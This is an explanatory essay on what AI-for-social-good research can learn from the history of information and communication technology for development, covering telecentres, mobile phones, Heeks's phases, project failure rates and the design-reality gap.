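# Lessons from information technology for development (ICTD) for AI for social good

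## What is ICTD, and what is AI for social good told to learn from it?

Information and communication technologies for development (ICTD) is the research and practice of using digital technology to improve life in poor communities. Many practitioners call it ICT4D, and some organisations have replaced both labels with "digital development". NetHope's *Digital Development Guidebook* (2024), a manual from a consortium of more than 65 non-profits, treats the terms as largely interchangeable. The field began to form in the 1990s, and its first main conference was in 2006.

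AI for social good is a younger field than ICTD. Its projects apply AI to problems such as health, education, farming or conservation, usually with a public or non-profit body. Some researchers call it AI for social impact. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) surveyed more than a thousand papers in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*. They told AI researchers that an older community had already tried to solve social problems with technology, and summarized its lessons in three paragraphs.

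### Who does the work, and for whom

University researchers, company laboratories, charities and governments all do ICTD. When a team from Microsoft Research India and the University of California, Berkeley, studied rural computer kiosks in India, the operators it thanked included the company ITC, the M. S. Swaminathan Research Foundation and Akshaya, a scheme of the Kerala state government. Most of the funding comes from governments, aid agencies, foundations and companies. The villagers who are supposed to benefit rarely commission the system and often pay little or nothing for it.

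A typical early project began around 1998 in Warana, a sugarcane-growing area of Maharashtra in western India. The federal government started it with computer kiosks for 70 villages, at a cost of $600,000 according to Time's *Development*. Each kiosk had a PC, a printer, backup power and a slow telephone connection. The central government provided 50 per cent of the funding, the state government 40 per cent and a local cooperative 10 per cent, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. Farmers would get market prices, weather forecasts and records of their dealings with the sugar and milk cooperatives. Time's *Wiring India's Villages* also reported hopes that the network would ease a more serious problem, which was that ripe cane loses sugar every day it stands uncut, and in the village of Pokhale the bigger farmers usually monopolised the only harvester.

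The Washington lecturers taught Warana as a case study of a failed kiosk project. Researchers then asked whether text messages could serve the same purpose as the kiosks, and Veeraraghavan (2007) described a Microsoft Research India project to replace the computers with mobile phones.

In 2025 AIM for Scale, an initiative led by the United Arab Emirates, also used text messages to send AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 Indian states, according to The National's opinion article *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026). That figure measures reach and does not show how many of those farmers changed their sowing date or whether they gained by it.

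AI for social good has no settled definition. Instead of defining it, Shi and colleagues listed eight areas of application, from agriculture to transport. In their collection, the yearly number of papers rose from 18 in 2008 to 246 in 2019. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the field more narrowly, as AI systems that developers design together with the affected communities, chiefly in low-resource settings, and that aim at measurable long-term improvement. The drawback of building one of ICTD's lessons, design with communities, into the definition is that it excludes systems that outsiders designed alone, even those that helped people.

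Academic groups lead much of this work, each with a partner organisation, which is the charity, hospital, public agency or community group that is meant to end up using the system. All the projects that Shi and colleagues studied in detail came from leading North American universities, and research grants usually paid for such work. Companies also run projects, often with more money. By 2026 the two fields were sharing funders. That year ICTworks, a website for ICTD practitioners, publicised a summit whose programme included OpenAI and Google as well as the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and the aid agencies of Norway, Britain, Germany and Sweden. The summit's second day covered who owns the data and the models, and who carries the risk.

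### From problem to routine use

On paper, projects in the two fields follow similar steps. Catholic Relief Services' *Organizational Guide to ICT4D* (2014), a manual for managers in aid organisations, describes the full sequence. A team first agrees on the goal and on who has a stake in it. It records how the future users work now and what would have to change, then picks or builds the technology and tests it with them. Next, it runs a pilot with a small group to check whether people can use the system and whether the organisation can support it. The team extends the system step by step only after the pilot, and then somebody has to keep it running, train newcomers, fix faults and measure results. According to the manual, deploying a system is only a small part of the total effort.

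The AI version is shorter. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, laid out four stages, which Majumdar and colleagues summarise:

1. The team immerses itself in the problem with the people concerned.
2. It trains a model to predict something useful.
3. It turns the predictions into recommended actions.
4. It tests the system in the field and deploys it.

A charity that sends volunteers to collect surplus food might use a model to estimate which volunteers are likely to accept a trip (stage two), then a second program to choose whom to ask (stage three). Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, cite a real collaboration of this kind.

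The four stages end at deployment, while the aid manual has two more after that. Wilder and Zhou argue that AI researchers often see deployment as the end of a project, and they ask who will maintain a system after the students and professors move on. Partner organisations in public health or social services rarely employ people who could do this.

Real projects also tend not to start at stage one. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues, 2021), which draws on two years of work in a Microsoft laboratory, reports that most projects begin when the partner hands over a dataset it has already collected or points to a public one. What the data can support then shapes the problem. One partner wanted a model to detect an author's subtle intentions in texts of one or two sentences, but it had only a small collection and no labels. The team and the partner settled on sorting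 the texts by topic, and labelled them together. This was useful to the partner, though not what it had asked for. Wilder and Zhou point out that academic careers also influence the choice of problem, since researchers who need a new method for a publication may steer towards problems that call for one. The community organisations interviewed for *Come to us first* (2024) wanted to lead this step themselves.

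Most of the papers that Shi and colleagues collected went no further than experiments on real data. Very few included a field test, and even fewer led to a system in routine use.

### What the survey told AI researchers

In section 5.4 of the survey, Shi and colleagues compare AI for social good with ICTD and remark that ICTD has arguably gone farther in bringing research into the field. They then make four claims, which they don't clearly separate and which have quite different support.

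The broadest lesson is that people, not technology, are central to any project's impact. Shi and colleagues argue that people generally resist outside intervention, so a large part of a researcher's job is to work out with them what they would accept. They cite no source for this, but it was already a common opinion among practitioners. IICD, a Dutch non-profit that ran ICTD projects in Africa and Latin America, said in its *Annual Report 2014* that digital technology is "10% of the game". TechChange, a company that helped to make the Catholic Relief Services manual, wrote in its blog post *The End of Boring PDFs* (2015) that organisational change matters more than new gadgets. These judgements carry some weight because they come from people with long experience, but nobody measured the 10%.

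The claim is too loose to be proved wrong, since every project involves people. A sharper version would say that differences in staff, leadership and trust explain more of the results than differences in technology do. An experimenter could test that by giving some clinics new software, others extra staff and training, and a third group both. If software alone produced similar gains everywhere, with little training or persuasion, that would count against the claim. Such evidence is scarce partly because of where developers test. In *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit*, J-PAL, a research network best known for randomised trials, objected that AI developers run their evaluations in controlled settings with the best digital infrastructure. Differences between clinics would show least in those settings.

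The second claim is that without local buy-in a project is unlikely to be sustainable. Shi and colleagues do give a source for this one, the 2014 manual described above, which they cite under NetHope's name. The manual cites sources for its figures on phone ownership and text-message reminders, but its two pages on sustainability give advice without citing any, and they don't compare projects that had local support with projects that lacked it. The survey also leaves out the manual's advice on finance. Catholic Relief Services names two components of sustainability and calls them equally essential. Operational sustainability depends mainly on lasting finance. Ownership sustainability depends on local partners and local government, and buy-in matters because it helps to build that ownership.

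### Buy-in, ownership and sustainability

Much of this literature blurs the distinctions between buy-in, ownership and sustainability. Buy-in is the willingness of the partner organisation and the people affected to accept and use a system. Ownership is control over a project's goals, money, staff, data and future. Sustainability means that the project keeps running and stays useful after the first funding ends and the outside team leaves.

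Any of them can occur without the others. Nurses may like a tool that runs on a foreign university's server and shuts down when the grant ends. A ministry may hold every contract and password for a system that its clerks avoid. A company with no local shareholders may keep a popular service running for years because customers pay for it.

Shi and colleagues also note, elsewhere in the survey, that a willing partner may care more about having an "AI story" to tell than about the problem the tool addresses, since a good story can bring in grants. They do not condemn this, and they ask whether five more social workers might do more good than a smoother flow of data. But an outside team could easily mistake that partner's enthusiasm for commitment to the tool.

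Funders also blur the terms. FAIR Forward (2026), the German development ministry's AI programme, concluded that start-up accelerators without "long-term ownership" tend to fail. Its Africa AI Accelerator had lacked an anchor institution that would stay responsible for it, a much weaker form of ownership than community control. The accelerator had also lost its planned technical partner in the pandemic, accepted a broad mix of teams and imposed an open-source rule that reduced participation. Because it had all these problems at once, the case can't show how much the missing institution mattered.

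To test the survey's claim, someone would have to record buy-in early, before a project's outcome is known, and check on the project some years after its funding ends. Asking about buy-in afterwards is nearly circular, because people speak warmly of projects that worked. The sample would need failed projects as well as surviving ones, and failed projects are hard to find in published papers because, as Shi and colleagues warn, authors often report only the challenges they overcame. Even a strong correlation would leave the direction of causation in doubt, since partners may commit more readily to projects that already look sound and well funded. Systems that last because staff have to use them would be difficult cases for the claim.

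### Amplification and incentives

The third claim is that technology only amplifies human forces that already exist. Shi and colleagues take it from *Geek Heresy* (2015), a book by Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft Research India. They repeat his example of social media, which he says aided revolution in Egypt, where local organisations were already strong, but not in Saudi Arabia, where they were not. The comparison illustrates the claim but is a weak test of it, because the two countries were chosen after the outcome was known and differed in many other ways.

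The AI projects in the survey add some support. Most of the deployed ones improved something that was already going on: wildlife rangers would have patrolled without an algorithm, and the city of Flint would still have replaced its contaminated water pipes. But these projects all reached deployment. If the ones that stalled had also served existing programmes, as many probably did, then having an existing programme does not explain success. The projects therefore support the modest claim that AI can make a working programme work better, but not the strong claim that this is all it can do. A test of the strong claim would compare the same technology in places that differed in capacity beforehand. If the claim is right, gains should shrink towards nothing where capacity was low, and large gains there would refute it.

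The last claim extends "human forces" to include incentives, and it does not come from ICTD. Its example is kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with other pairs. Early researchers worked on finding the best set of swaps. But transplant centres prefer to do as many transplants as they can in house, for profit and convenience, so they tend to keep their easily matched pairs and send the hard ones to the national exchange. This leaves even the best algorithm with a poor pool of pairs to match. Shi and colleagues cite two papers on matching rules that would encourage centres to report all their patients.

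This claim has the clearest mechanism of the four and is the easiest to check, by changing the rule and counting whether centres register more of their easy pairs. The survey reports that researchers designed such rules but gives no count of what centres did under them. The example is also in tension with the third claim. If a matching rule can change what hospitals want to do, the technology does more than amplify their existing motives.

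## What has ICTD tried since the 1990s, and what changed its mind?

Hopes that communication technology would speed development are older than the internet. In the early 1960s UNESCO's General Conference commissioned Wilbur Schramm, an American communication scholar, to study what the mass media could do for poor countries. The resulting book, *Mass Media and National Development* (1964), covered television, radio, film and the press. A 1971 bibliography summarized the book as showing how countries could use the media as "a weapon against ignorance, hunger and disease" and so grow faster.

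Donors liked this idea partly because knowledge seemed cheap to give away. *Technological Revolution, Evolution and New Dependencies* (Kleine and Unwin, 2009) cites President Truman's 1949 inaugural address, which contrasted America's limited material resources with its inexhaustible technical knowledge. Sharing that knowledge was expected to raise living standards without redistributing wealth. In practice, radio and television mostly carried expert advice to people who had not asked for it, and often changed little. By the time the internet arrived, people who used theatre in development work were replacing such messages with productions that drew on the audience's ideas. Kleine and Unwin complain that the internet's enthusiasts learned little from this work.

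### Computers before the internet

A statistical institute in Kolkata installed the first digital computer in a developing country in 1956. Richard Heeks, who studies digital development at the University of Manchester, has divided the decades since into numbered phases. He described the first three in *The ICT4D 2.0 Manifesto* (Heeks, 2009) and asked whether a fourth had begun in *ICT4D 3.0?* (Heeks, 2020).

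| Phase | Period | Typical technology | Main issue | View of poor people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1960s to mid-1990s | PC database | The technology's potential | "Who?" |
| 1.0 | Mid-1990s to mid- or late 2000s | Telecentre | Readiness and availability | Consumers |
| 2.0 | From the mid- or late 2000s | Mobile phone | Uptake and impact | Innovators and producers |
| 3.0 | Proposed in 2020 | Digital platform | Impact | Innovators and producers |

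The "Who?" is Heeks's own entry. In phase 0.0, governments used computers for internal administration, and in the 1980s companies began using them too, in the hope of economic growth. Hardly anyone expected villagers to use them.

Heeks warns that the phases have no sharp boundaries. They are also a better guide to what excited donors and researchers than to what people used. In 2009 he estimated that about 80 per cent of people in developing countries had access to a radio and half to a television.

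Some researchers already doubted in phase 0.0 that machines would do much by themselves. In 1988 the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a worldwide body of computing societies, sponsored a conference in New Delhi on the social implications of computers in developing countries. According to a summary from The Communication Initiative, its four themes were the importance of context, cooperative design, the need for countries to develop their own technology, and the view that information technology is only one element of any effort at change. The conference led to a permanent working group in 1989. *Past Practices, Current Debates and Disputes* (Davison, Díaz Andrade and colleagues, 2024), a history of the group by its members, describes a New Delhi paper that argued cultural barriers were harder to deal with than technical ones.

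So Shi and colleagues' 2020 advice to AI researchers, that people matter more than technology, was at least 32 years old. But it had little effect on practice. Davison and colleagues describe the early conference papers as enthusiastic, more descriptive than analytical, and generally lacking any account of what happened to systems in the long run. Heeks adds that each new area of application attracts a rush of newcomers, who have to learn again that users should take part in design.

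### The telecentre years

The internet brought the newcomers of the 1990s to ICTD. It became generally available just as aid agencies were setting targets for reducing poverty, which the UN formalised in September 2000 as the Millennium Development Goals. The agencies wanted a way to meet their targets, and Heeks called the technologies "new tools in search of a purpose".

In 1997 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said that information technology could have revolutionary consequences for fields such as farming, health and education. The Asian Development Bank suggested that poor countries could "leapfrog" to a knowledge-based economy. A 1998 report that Mansell and Wehn edited for a UN working group found many benefits, but also that the new technologies had barely affected many people in the poorest countries and had hurt some by disrupting their livelihoods.

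People called the gap in access between rich and poor the "digital divide", and closing it became a goal in itself. Iazzolino and Stremlau (2024), in *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development*, date African policymakers' first interest to the African Information Society Initiative of 1996. The World Bank devoted its 1998 World Development Report to knowledge and hosted infoDev, which funded ICT projects. Canada's International Development Research Centre ran a similar programme, Acacia, for Africa.

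Most of these efforts led to the telecentre. The model came from remote rural areas of Europe and North America, where "telecottages" had given people shared access to computers in the 1980s. Heeks explains that donors took it up quickly because they had little time to show results, and a telecentre was quick to install and easy to see. It also needed equipment, which the ICT companies in most of the donors' forums were glad to sell. Telecentre projects such as InforCauca in Colombia, the CLICs in Mali and Gyandoot in India were meant to bring poor communities information and services on health, education and government. As late as 2005, Microsoft, the Canadian centre and the Swiss aid agency were backing a new support network, telecentre.org.

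The G8 created a Digital Opportunities Task Force in 2000, and the UN formed its own ICT Task Force in 2001. The UN's telecommunications agency then organised the World Summit on the Information Society, which drew 11,000 delegates to Geneva in 2003 and 19,401 participants to Tunis in 2005. Kleine and Unwin saw little progress afterwards in getting the poorest people access to information, and no significant effect yet from the alliance that replaced the UN task force. They thought small projects by local organisations, such as women's networks and citizens' news sites, had done much more good, though these received far less attention from the summits. This was a judgement, since by their own account the field had until recently lacked good ways to evaluate projects.

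Some critics had asked why aid money should go to computers where people lacked clean water. Heeks's answer is that communities need both, and that poor people sometimes choose to spend their own money on ICT first. Other critics warned of dependence on foreign technology, or expected it to widen social divisions. Telecentres were partly the idea of critics who worried about unequal access. These critics had the most influence on what donors did, because their complaint implied a remedy, which was subsidised public access.

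Heeks sums up the results as "failure, restriction, and anecdote". Many telecentres closed or never delivered what their sponsors had promised, each one reached few people, and much of the evidence of success came from people with an interest in reporting it. By 2009, fewer than one in 200 African villages had an internet connection through a PC. Davison and colleagues report a more favourable view, that telecentres introduced people to computers and so prepared them for later uses. This is hard to test, because someone who first used a computer at a telecentre might otherwise have done so a few years later in a cybercafé.

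The field learned more from its specific mistakes than from the overall verdict. Planners assumed that villagers lacked information and that the internet would supply it, but much of what a small farmer needed to know did not exist in digital form. They also assumed that poor people had nobody to send messages to, but migration had scattered families across cities and countries, as demand for mobile phones soon showed.

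Planners also thought they knew what people needed. In the Namma Dhwani project in southern India, the organisers wired loudspeakers around a village to broadcast "developmental" information. Villagers once cut the wires and connected the speakers to a sound system to play music while they paraded a statue of the god Ganesha. Heeks writes that when people could say freely what they wanted from ICT, they often asked for help with jobs and income, and for entertainment.

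Phase 1.0 had corrected the belief that computers were a matter for governments and companies, but it wrongly assumed that a good design from outside, copied from village to village, would meet poor people's needs. Donors were slow to give up this assumption. For example, a partnership of African governments had an e-schools project, which companies including Cisco, HP and Microsoft were installing in six schools in each of 16 countries. An early review found that the project had not drawn enough on earlier experience.

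### Builders and critics

Lessons spread so poorly partly because the people who studied ICTD had different training and read different things. Heeks describes three groups. Computer scientists built systems that often worked technically but did nothing for development. Scholars of information systems, the discipline behind the IFIP group, could explain the human and political reasons for failure, but in his view some had become so absorbed in context that they lost track of the technology. Development scholars had turned away from technology in the 1980s in reaction to the big technical schemes of earlier decades, leaving ICTD to equipment sellers and a few believers.

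Microsoft Research India, which opened in early 2005, did both kinds of work in one laboratory. Indrani Medhi, an assistant researcher there, developed a text-free computer interface for people who could not read. She worked for many hours with illiterate domestic workers in three poor communities in Bangalore, and the team replaced the text with cartoons, spoken feedback and a short film dramatising the program's purpose. According to Microsoft (2006), novices could use it without any help, and the film was crucial. The program was meant to help the women find jobs, but these results show only that they could use it and preferred it to one with text.

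Other researchers at the laboratory examined existing projects instead of building new ones. Renee Kuriyan, Kentaro Toyama and Isha Ray studied computer kiosks in Kerala, whose operators were supposed to serve social causes while running a viable business. They found these two goals hard to reconcile, both in the villages and in higher-level politics.

Toyama and AnnaLee Saxenian, a dean at Berkeley, wanted the two sides to meet under academic rules. This led to the first International Conference on Information and Communication Technologies and Development, held in Berkeley in May 2006, which drew nearly 200 researchers and students. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names chose 16 of the 140 submissions for talks and 22 for posters. Microsoft Research India's own scientists contributed to six of the accepted papers. The organisers also asked for well-presented negative results, which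 was unusual in a field that relied on success stories.

When Khaled (2005) forwarded the conference's *Call for Papers* to a mailing list of internet researchers, Ned Rossiter of the University of Ulster objected the same day that its claim to be "first" was plainly false. He mentioned the UN summits and a critical conference due in Amsterdam the following week, and recommended "a little modesty and basic research". He did not mention the IFIP group, which held its eighth conference that year. The organisers defended the claim by saying that earlier meetings had brought charities and governments together but had not focused on scholarship. That was unfair to the IFIP group, which had been publishing academic proceedings for years.

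The split narrowed, at least among the organisers. dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists further conferences in Bangalore (2007), Doha (2009) and London (2010). Heeks was one of three editors of the Doha proceedings, and Unwin and Kleine edited the London proceedings with Toyama.

An imbalance in who does the research lasted longer. Davison and colleagues count 105 members in the IFIP group, 47 of them in Britain or Norway and four in India. They also report that scholars from poorer countries are generally under-represented in the field's leading journals. In 2020 the group removed "developing countries" from its name but kept "development".

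### Mobile phones and poor people as producers

Many poor people bought mobile phones during the years when donors were opening telecentres. Mobile subscribers worldwide rose from 215 million in 1997 to 3.3 billion in 2007, according to Kleine and Unwin. Iazzolino and Stremlau report that subscriptions in Africa rose from 87 million in 2005 to 700 million in 2012.

Phone companies had achieved this, helped by prepaid credit, which suited customers with small and irregular incomes. This embarrassed the aid agencies, and Heeks describes the feeling that they had been busy with subsidised telecentres and "oblivious to the market-driven mobile tsunami around them". Some concluded that outsiders should stay out altogether, because the market would bring the poor whatever was useful to them. Heeks does not go that far. He points out that interventions outside the market lay behind the first computers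 and the internet, and that even One Laptop per Child, a scheme for cheap children's computers, prompted commercial rivals.

Phase 2.0 did drop the picture of poor people as recipients. Heeks collected cases of people who had adapted the phone to their own needs. Street vendors took orders through free missed calls from regular customers. People sent each other phone credit as a form of money. Back-street workshops put basic circuits into the cases of expensive phones, for buyers who wanted the look but could not afford the real thing. He admits that these were mostly anecdotes, the kind of evidence he had criticised in the telecentre years. They show that such invention happens, but he could not say how common it was or how much anyone earned from it.

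The practical advice changed as well. Heeks recommended that projects start from technology people already had, including radio, and put less effort into new pilots and more into assessing and extending what existed. He also wanted designers to work alongside communities, but warned that this was harder than it sounded, because the people who turn up to design meetings are often a small, vocal elite and may say what they think the designers want to hear. Funders and aid organisations later put much of this advice into the Principles for Digital Development. The advice did not prevent a new wave of small phone pilots in health, or the backlash against them.

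Phones brought losses too. Telecentres had been shared places, and some had helped to form or strengthen community groups, often with a trained local person who passed on online information to people who could not read it. Phones belonged to individuals, and Heeks feared that this would weaken community ties and bring out inequality within households. He also noted reports of domestic violence associated with the spread of phones.

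Access also did not lead to development as quickly as people had hoped. Davison and colleagues observe that many Africans now carry a phone far more powerful than the laptop One Laptop per Child once promised them, yet the expected leap in education and incomes has not come. They add that people everywhere also use the internet for gossip and selfies. This criticism is too sweeping if applied to phones in general, because mobile money had measurable effects, but it is fair to the original forecast, which was based on the belief that access was the main thing missing.

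### Platforms, data and the question of a third phase

By the time Heeks wrote his 2020 paper, the digital world was no longer mainly Western. Africa's share of internet users had grown from 1 per cent in 2001 to 11 per cent in 2018, while North America's had fallen from 30 to 8. Digital technology was becoming part of ordinary life in poor countries, and much of it ran through platforms such as Uber or Facebook, where outside producers and customers deal with each other. Heeks estimates that at least seven million people in poorer countries do paid online tasks through labour platforms, and that tens of millions drive or make deliveries for such platforms.

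Both earlier phases treated technology as a tool that a project might choose for a particular goal. Heeks argues that this no longer fits, since people now reach work, money and government through digital systems whether or not a project exists. Whoever owns and manages a platform shapes the terms on which people use it. He proposes calling the new phase "digital-for-development", though he presents it as an emerging pattern and not an established fact.

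Researchers also began to study harm to poor people who were included in digital systems, such as drivers whose pay an algorithm sets. In phase 1.0, the fear had been that poor people would be left out. The second part of *ICT4D 3.0?* finds that digital technologies tend to reproduce and intensify the competitive logic that already governs an economy. In the first part, Heeks mentions AI only briefly, as one of the technologies that would matter in the medium term.

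### ICTD researchers on AI

Iazzolino and Stremlau were among the first to place AI for social good in the history of ICTD, and they focus on the changing role of companies. In the early decades, they write, computer firms sold machines to governments, for uses such as Nigeria's census or government payroll in Kenya, without claiming to promote development. Companies stayed at the margins of ICTD in the 1990s, then joined as partners and donors in the 2000s. Now, they argue, American technology companies use the language of social good to gain influence over policy and access to data, and governments come to rely on their services.

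Their evidence comes from more than 30 interviews with donors, officials, aid workers and company staff between 2017 and 2022, held in person in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa and remotely elsewhere. These interviews can show who has influence and how they talk about it, but not whether a given project left people better or worse off. The argument also fits some AI projects better than others, since the deployed projects that Shi and colleagues examined came from universities.

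In July 2025, as large donors were cutting their aid budgets, Zaber and Khene of the Institute of Development Studies in Britain wrote in *Beyond digital rights* (2025) that the tendency towards universal AI solutions contradicts decades of learning about the need to adapt to context. The complaint would have been familiar in New Delhi in 1988. They also wrote that most initiatives cluster in a few African countries that already have a digital industry, such as Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and that AI agents could automate decisions about communities that had no say in them.

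The mobile phone complicates the first of these points. It was a fairly standard commercial product, and it reached far more poor people than any system that researchers had tailored to a village. The adapting happened afterwards, in the pricing and in how people used it. A general AI model might spread in the same way, but its errors can be harder to notice. A caller can tell at once when a call has failed, while a farmer may not notice that a forecast or a piece of advice is wrong until the season is over.

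In *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools*, Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026) studied in detail Commons Connect, a planning tool for Indian villages from a non-profit based at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Its makers started from the complaint that public money for wells, ponds and dams was reaching villages very unevenly, and that local elites dominated the meetings where villagers requested it. The tool uses machine learning on satellite and environmental data to map water, crops and changes in the landscape. Local people trained as "landscape stewards" then go from settlement to settlement and add what satellites can't see, such as which caste groups can use a well and whether it needs repair. The villagers agree on a list of requests, and the tool turns it into a report for the village council.

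The staff told users not to trust the tool blindly. One steward estimated that the map differed from conditions on the ground by 10 to 20 per cent, and said that they took the villagers' word when the two differed. Ganapathy and colleagues conclude that a project should start from the problem and its causes, not from what AI can do, and that the AI's contribution here may have been "more incremental than transformative". Much of the gain they describe came from holding meetings in settlements whose residents had rarely attended council meetings.

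Ganapathy and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. They heard from 58 people, including 25 community members, and the non-profit put them in touch with the partner organisations that arranged the visits. They learned the views of the poorest villagers mostly through staff and stewards. The final report was only in English, a first obstacle in villages that work in Hindi or Gujarati. The tool was still in its pilot stage, and they do not claim that any wells or ponds had yet gone to the people who had been missing out.

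## How often do projects fail, and why do working systems fail in the field?

In *Information Technology, Government and Development*, Heeks (1998) reported on a workshop where he had offered a "guesstimate" that up to 80 per cent of public-sector computer systems could count as failures. The figure could be this high because his definition of failure covered much more than systems that never ran.

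### What counts as a failure

Heeks, Mundy and Salazar (1999), in *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail*, described four kinds of failure, with examples from British and American health care:

- In a total failure, nobody ever puts the system into use, or staff abandon it at once. The London Ambulance Service's new dispatch computers broke down within hours, and crews could not reach emergencies in time.
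- In a partial failure, the system runs but misses major goals or has significant unwanted effects. The University of Virginia Medical Center got an information system three years late, at three times the planned cost.
- In a sustainability failure, the system succeeds at first and fails after a year or so. Some British hospitals got systems for analysing their mix of patients fully working, but staff had little enthusiasm for them and the hospitals eventually switched them off.
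- In a replication failure, a pilot succeeds but nobody can repeat it elsewhere. Heeks and colleagues remarked that health computing conferences are full of these, because speakers describe the pilot and the audience never hears what happened next.

Only a project that has already succeeded somewhere can suffer a sustainability or replication failure, so the label depends on when and where someone evaluates it. An evaluator who visits in the first year may record a success, while one who comes after the donor and its consultants have left may find the machines switched off. A verdict can also improve with time. In *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, Heeks's research group at the University of Manchester classed the British health service's £12.4 billion computer programme as a partial failure, but acknowledged that people might call it a success three, five or ten years later.

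### The estimates and what they rest on

In 2003 Heeks estimated that 35 per cent of e-government projects in developing countries were total failures, 50 per cent were partial failures and 15 per cent were successes. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) quotes his definition of success: most groups with a stake in the project reached their major goals and suffered no significant undesirable outcomes. By this strict test, a system that met three of its four major goals would be a partial failure, as would one that hardly anybody used. The 35 per cent is therefore more informative than the 85 per cent that people get by adding the two kinds of failure.

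The evidence for these figures is thin. *The Origins of Failure* (Masiero, 2016) describes them as drawn from survey data. The eGovernment for Development Information Exchange, the Manchester project that publicised them, gave them only as estimates in *Success and Failure in eGovernment Projects* (2011), alongside more than thirty case studies it had commissioned from around the world. Those cases can help explain why projects fail, but they are not a random sample, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

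The figures also cover government systems only, and they don't show that poor countries do worse. Heeks's 1998 guess of up to 80 per cent was for the public sector in general, and the 2003 total for developing countries is 85 per cent, but both numbers are too rough for the difference to be meaningful. Heeks and colleagues also cited research that found that half of all computer-based information systems fail. A high failure rate in ICTD is weak evidence that foreign designers or poor infrastructure are to blame, since large computer projects often go wrong in rich countries too.

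The World Bank's count is better documented. *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reviewed $4.2 billion of support for information and communication technology over fiscal years 2003 to 2010. It found that 60 per cent of the loans for reforming telecommunications markets achieved their objectives, but that efforts to extend access to places companies would not serve were "largely unsuccessful". Some 74 per cent of all the Bank's projects, about 1,300 of them, included a technology component, and the evaluators called the record of these components modest.

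Only 30 per cent of the Bank's projects to increase internet access met their objectives, and this is the figure people remember. Vota (2011), in *A Great Success*, turned it into a headline about a 70 per cent failure rate, which others later stretched to cover the Bank's technology work in general. In *How evaluations get reported* (2012), LIRNEasia, a research organisation that studies telecommunications policy in Asia, objected to a claim that 80 per cent of the Bank's efforts had failed. That claim would make sense only if 80 per cent of the money had gone into the targeted projects.

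LIRNEasia also noticed that some of the failures followed from successes. The evaluators reported that private phone companies had overtaken most of the subsidised access programmes, in some cases because of market reforms the Bank had supported. In such cases villagers got phones even though the project missed its target, so the 70 per cent failure rate doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the intended users were left without a connection.

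David McKenzie, an economist in the World Bank's own research department, had a more basic objection, that the evaluators judged each project by the objectives in its loan documents, which a country can reach without the Bank's help. A project can also miss its objective and still do a lot of good. The evaluators credited reforms in Armenia with raising mobile penetration from 10 per cent in 2005 to 85 per cent in 2009, but phones were spreading quickly in most countries during those years. McKenzie wanted a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. He suggested that spending a couple of million dollars out of $4.2 billion on proper evaluation would have been reasonable.

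Dodson, Sterling and Bennett (2012) reviewed forty articles published in the journal *Information Technologies & International Development* between 2003 and 2010 to find what projects that fell short had in common. They checked whether each article stated clear development objectives and whether the team had used baseline data (measurements from before the project) in its design. They also recorded whether the plan came from above or from the community, and whether the project centred on the technology or on the people. They concluded that top-down, technology-centred projects with vague goals contributed to disappointing results.

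This fits what practitioners say, but the study's method can't establish it. Dodson and colleagues judged each project's approach and its result from the same article, whose author already knew how the project had turned out. A researcher disappointed by the result may well describe the plan as too top-down. Journal articles also leave out most of what companies do, including building the mobile phone networks, which succeeded with a top-down, technology-centred approach.

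All these counts start from what project owners chose to write down. The Bank's evaluators worked largely from project reports and interviews with the staff who had run the projects. Many failures go unreported, so published work probably understates failure, while collections of failure cases overstate it. The counts also use different measures. Heeks judges projects by whether stakeholders reached their goals, and the Bank by whether the loan reached its target. Failure is clearly common, and most government systems probably miss at least one important goal, but any exact percentage is a guess. The failure rate for AI projects is even harder to estimate because most published projects never reached the field.

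### The design-reality gap

Many failed systems did what their builders had designed them to do. Heeks explains these failures with the "design-reality gap". Every design contains assumptions about who will use the system, what they know, what they want and what equipment they have. The further these assumptions are from local conditions, the greater the risk of failure.

He compares design and reality on seven dimensions, whose initials spell ITPOSMO. Heeks and colleagues illustrated them with a British hospital's trial of an expert system for bowel examinations. Expert systems are an early kind of AI that applies rules taken from human specialists.

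| Dimension | What to compare | The hospital's expert system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The data the system uses and produces, and the data people have and want | It produced statistics that few people wanted |
| Technology | The equipment and networks it needs, and those in place | It needed more powerful equipment than the hospital had |
| Processes | How the design expects people to work, and how they work | It automated decisions that staff had made themselves |
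| Objectives and values | What the design is for, and what the people involved care about | Medical staff feared automation, and senior managers had other priorities |
| Staffing and skills | The people and abilities it needs, and those available | Staff found it hard to use |
| Management systems and structures | The organisation it assumes, and the one that exists | Little difference |
| Other resources | The time and money it needs, and what there is | It was slow and expensive to run |

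The hospital abandoned the pilot. Heeks and colleagues contrasted it with ComputerLink, which connected 26 AIDS patients at home with each other and with an electronic encyclopaedia. It ran on basic PCs, cost $350 per patient, and needed part of one nurse's time. It also helped patients look for information and company, which they were already doing. Over six months, each patient used it about 300 times on average.

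Most systems need some gap between their design and current conditions, because they are meant to change something. Heeks and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which a larger change may bring larger benefits but also a greater risk of failure.

Heeks (2003), in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, turned the model into a scoring exercise. The scorer rates the gap between what the design requires and current conditions on each of seven dimensions, from 0 (no difference) through 5 (some change) to 10 (complete and radical change). The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 70.

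| Total | Outlook if the team does nothing to close the gaps |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | The project may well succeed |
| 15 to 28 | It might be a partial failure |
| 29 to 42 | It might fail totally, or might well be a partial failure |
| 43 to 56 | It may well fail |
| 57 to 70 | It will almost certainly fail |

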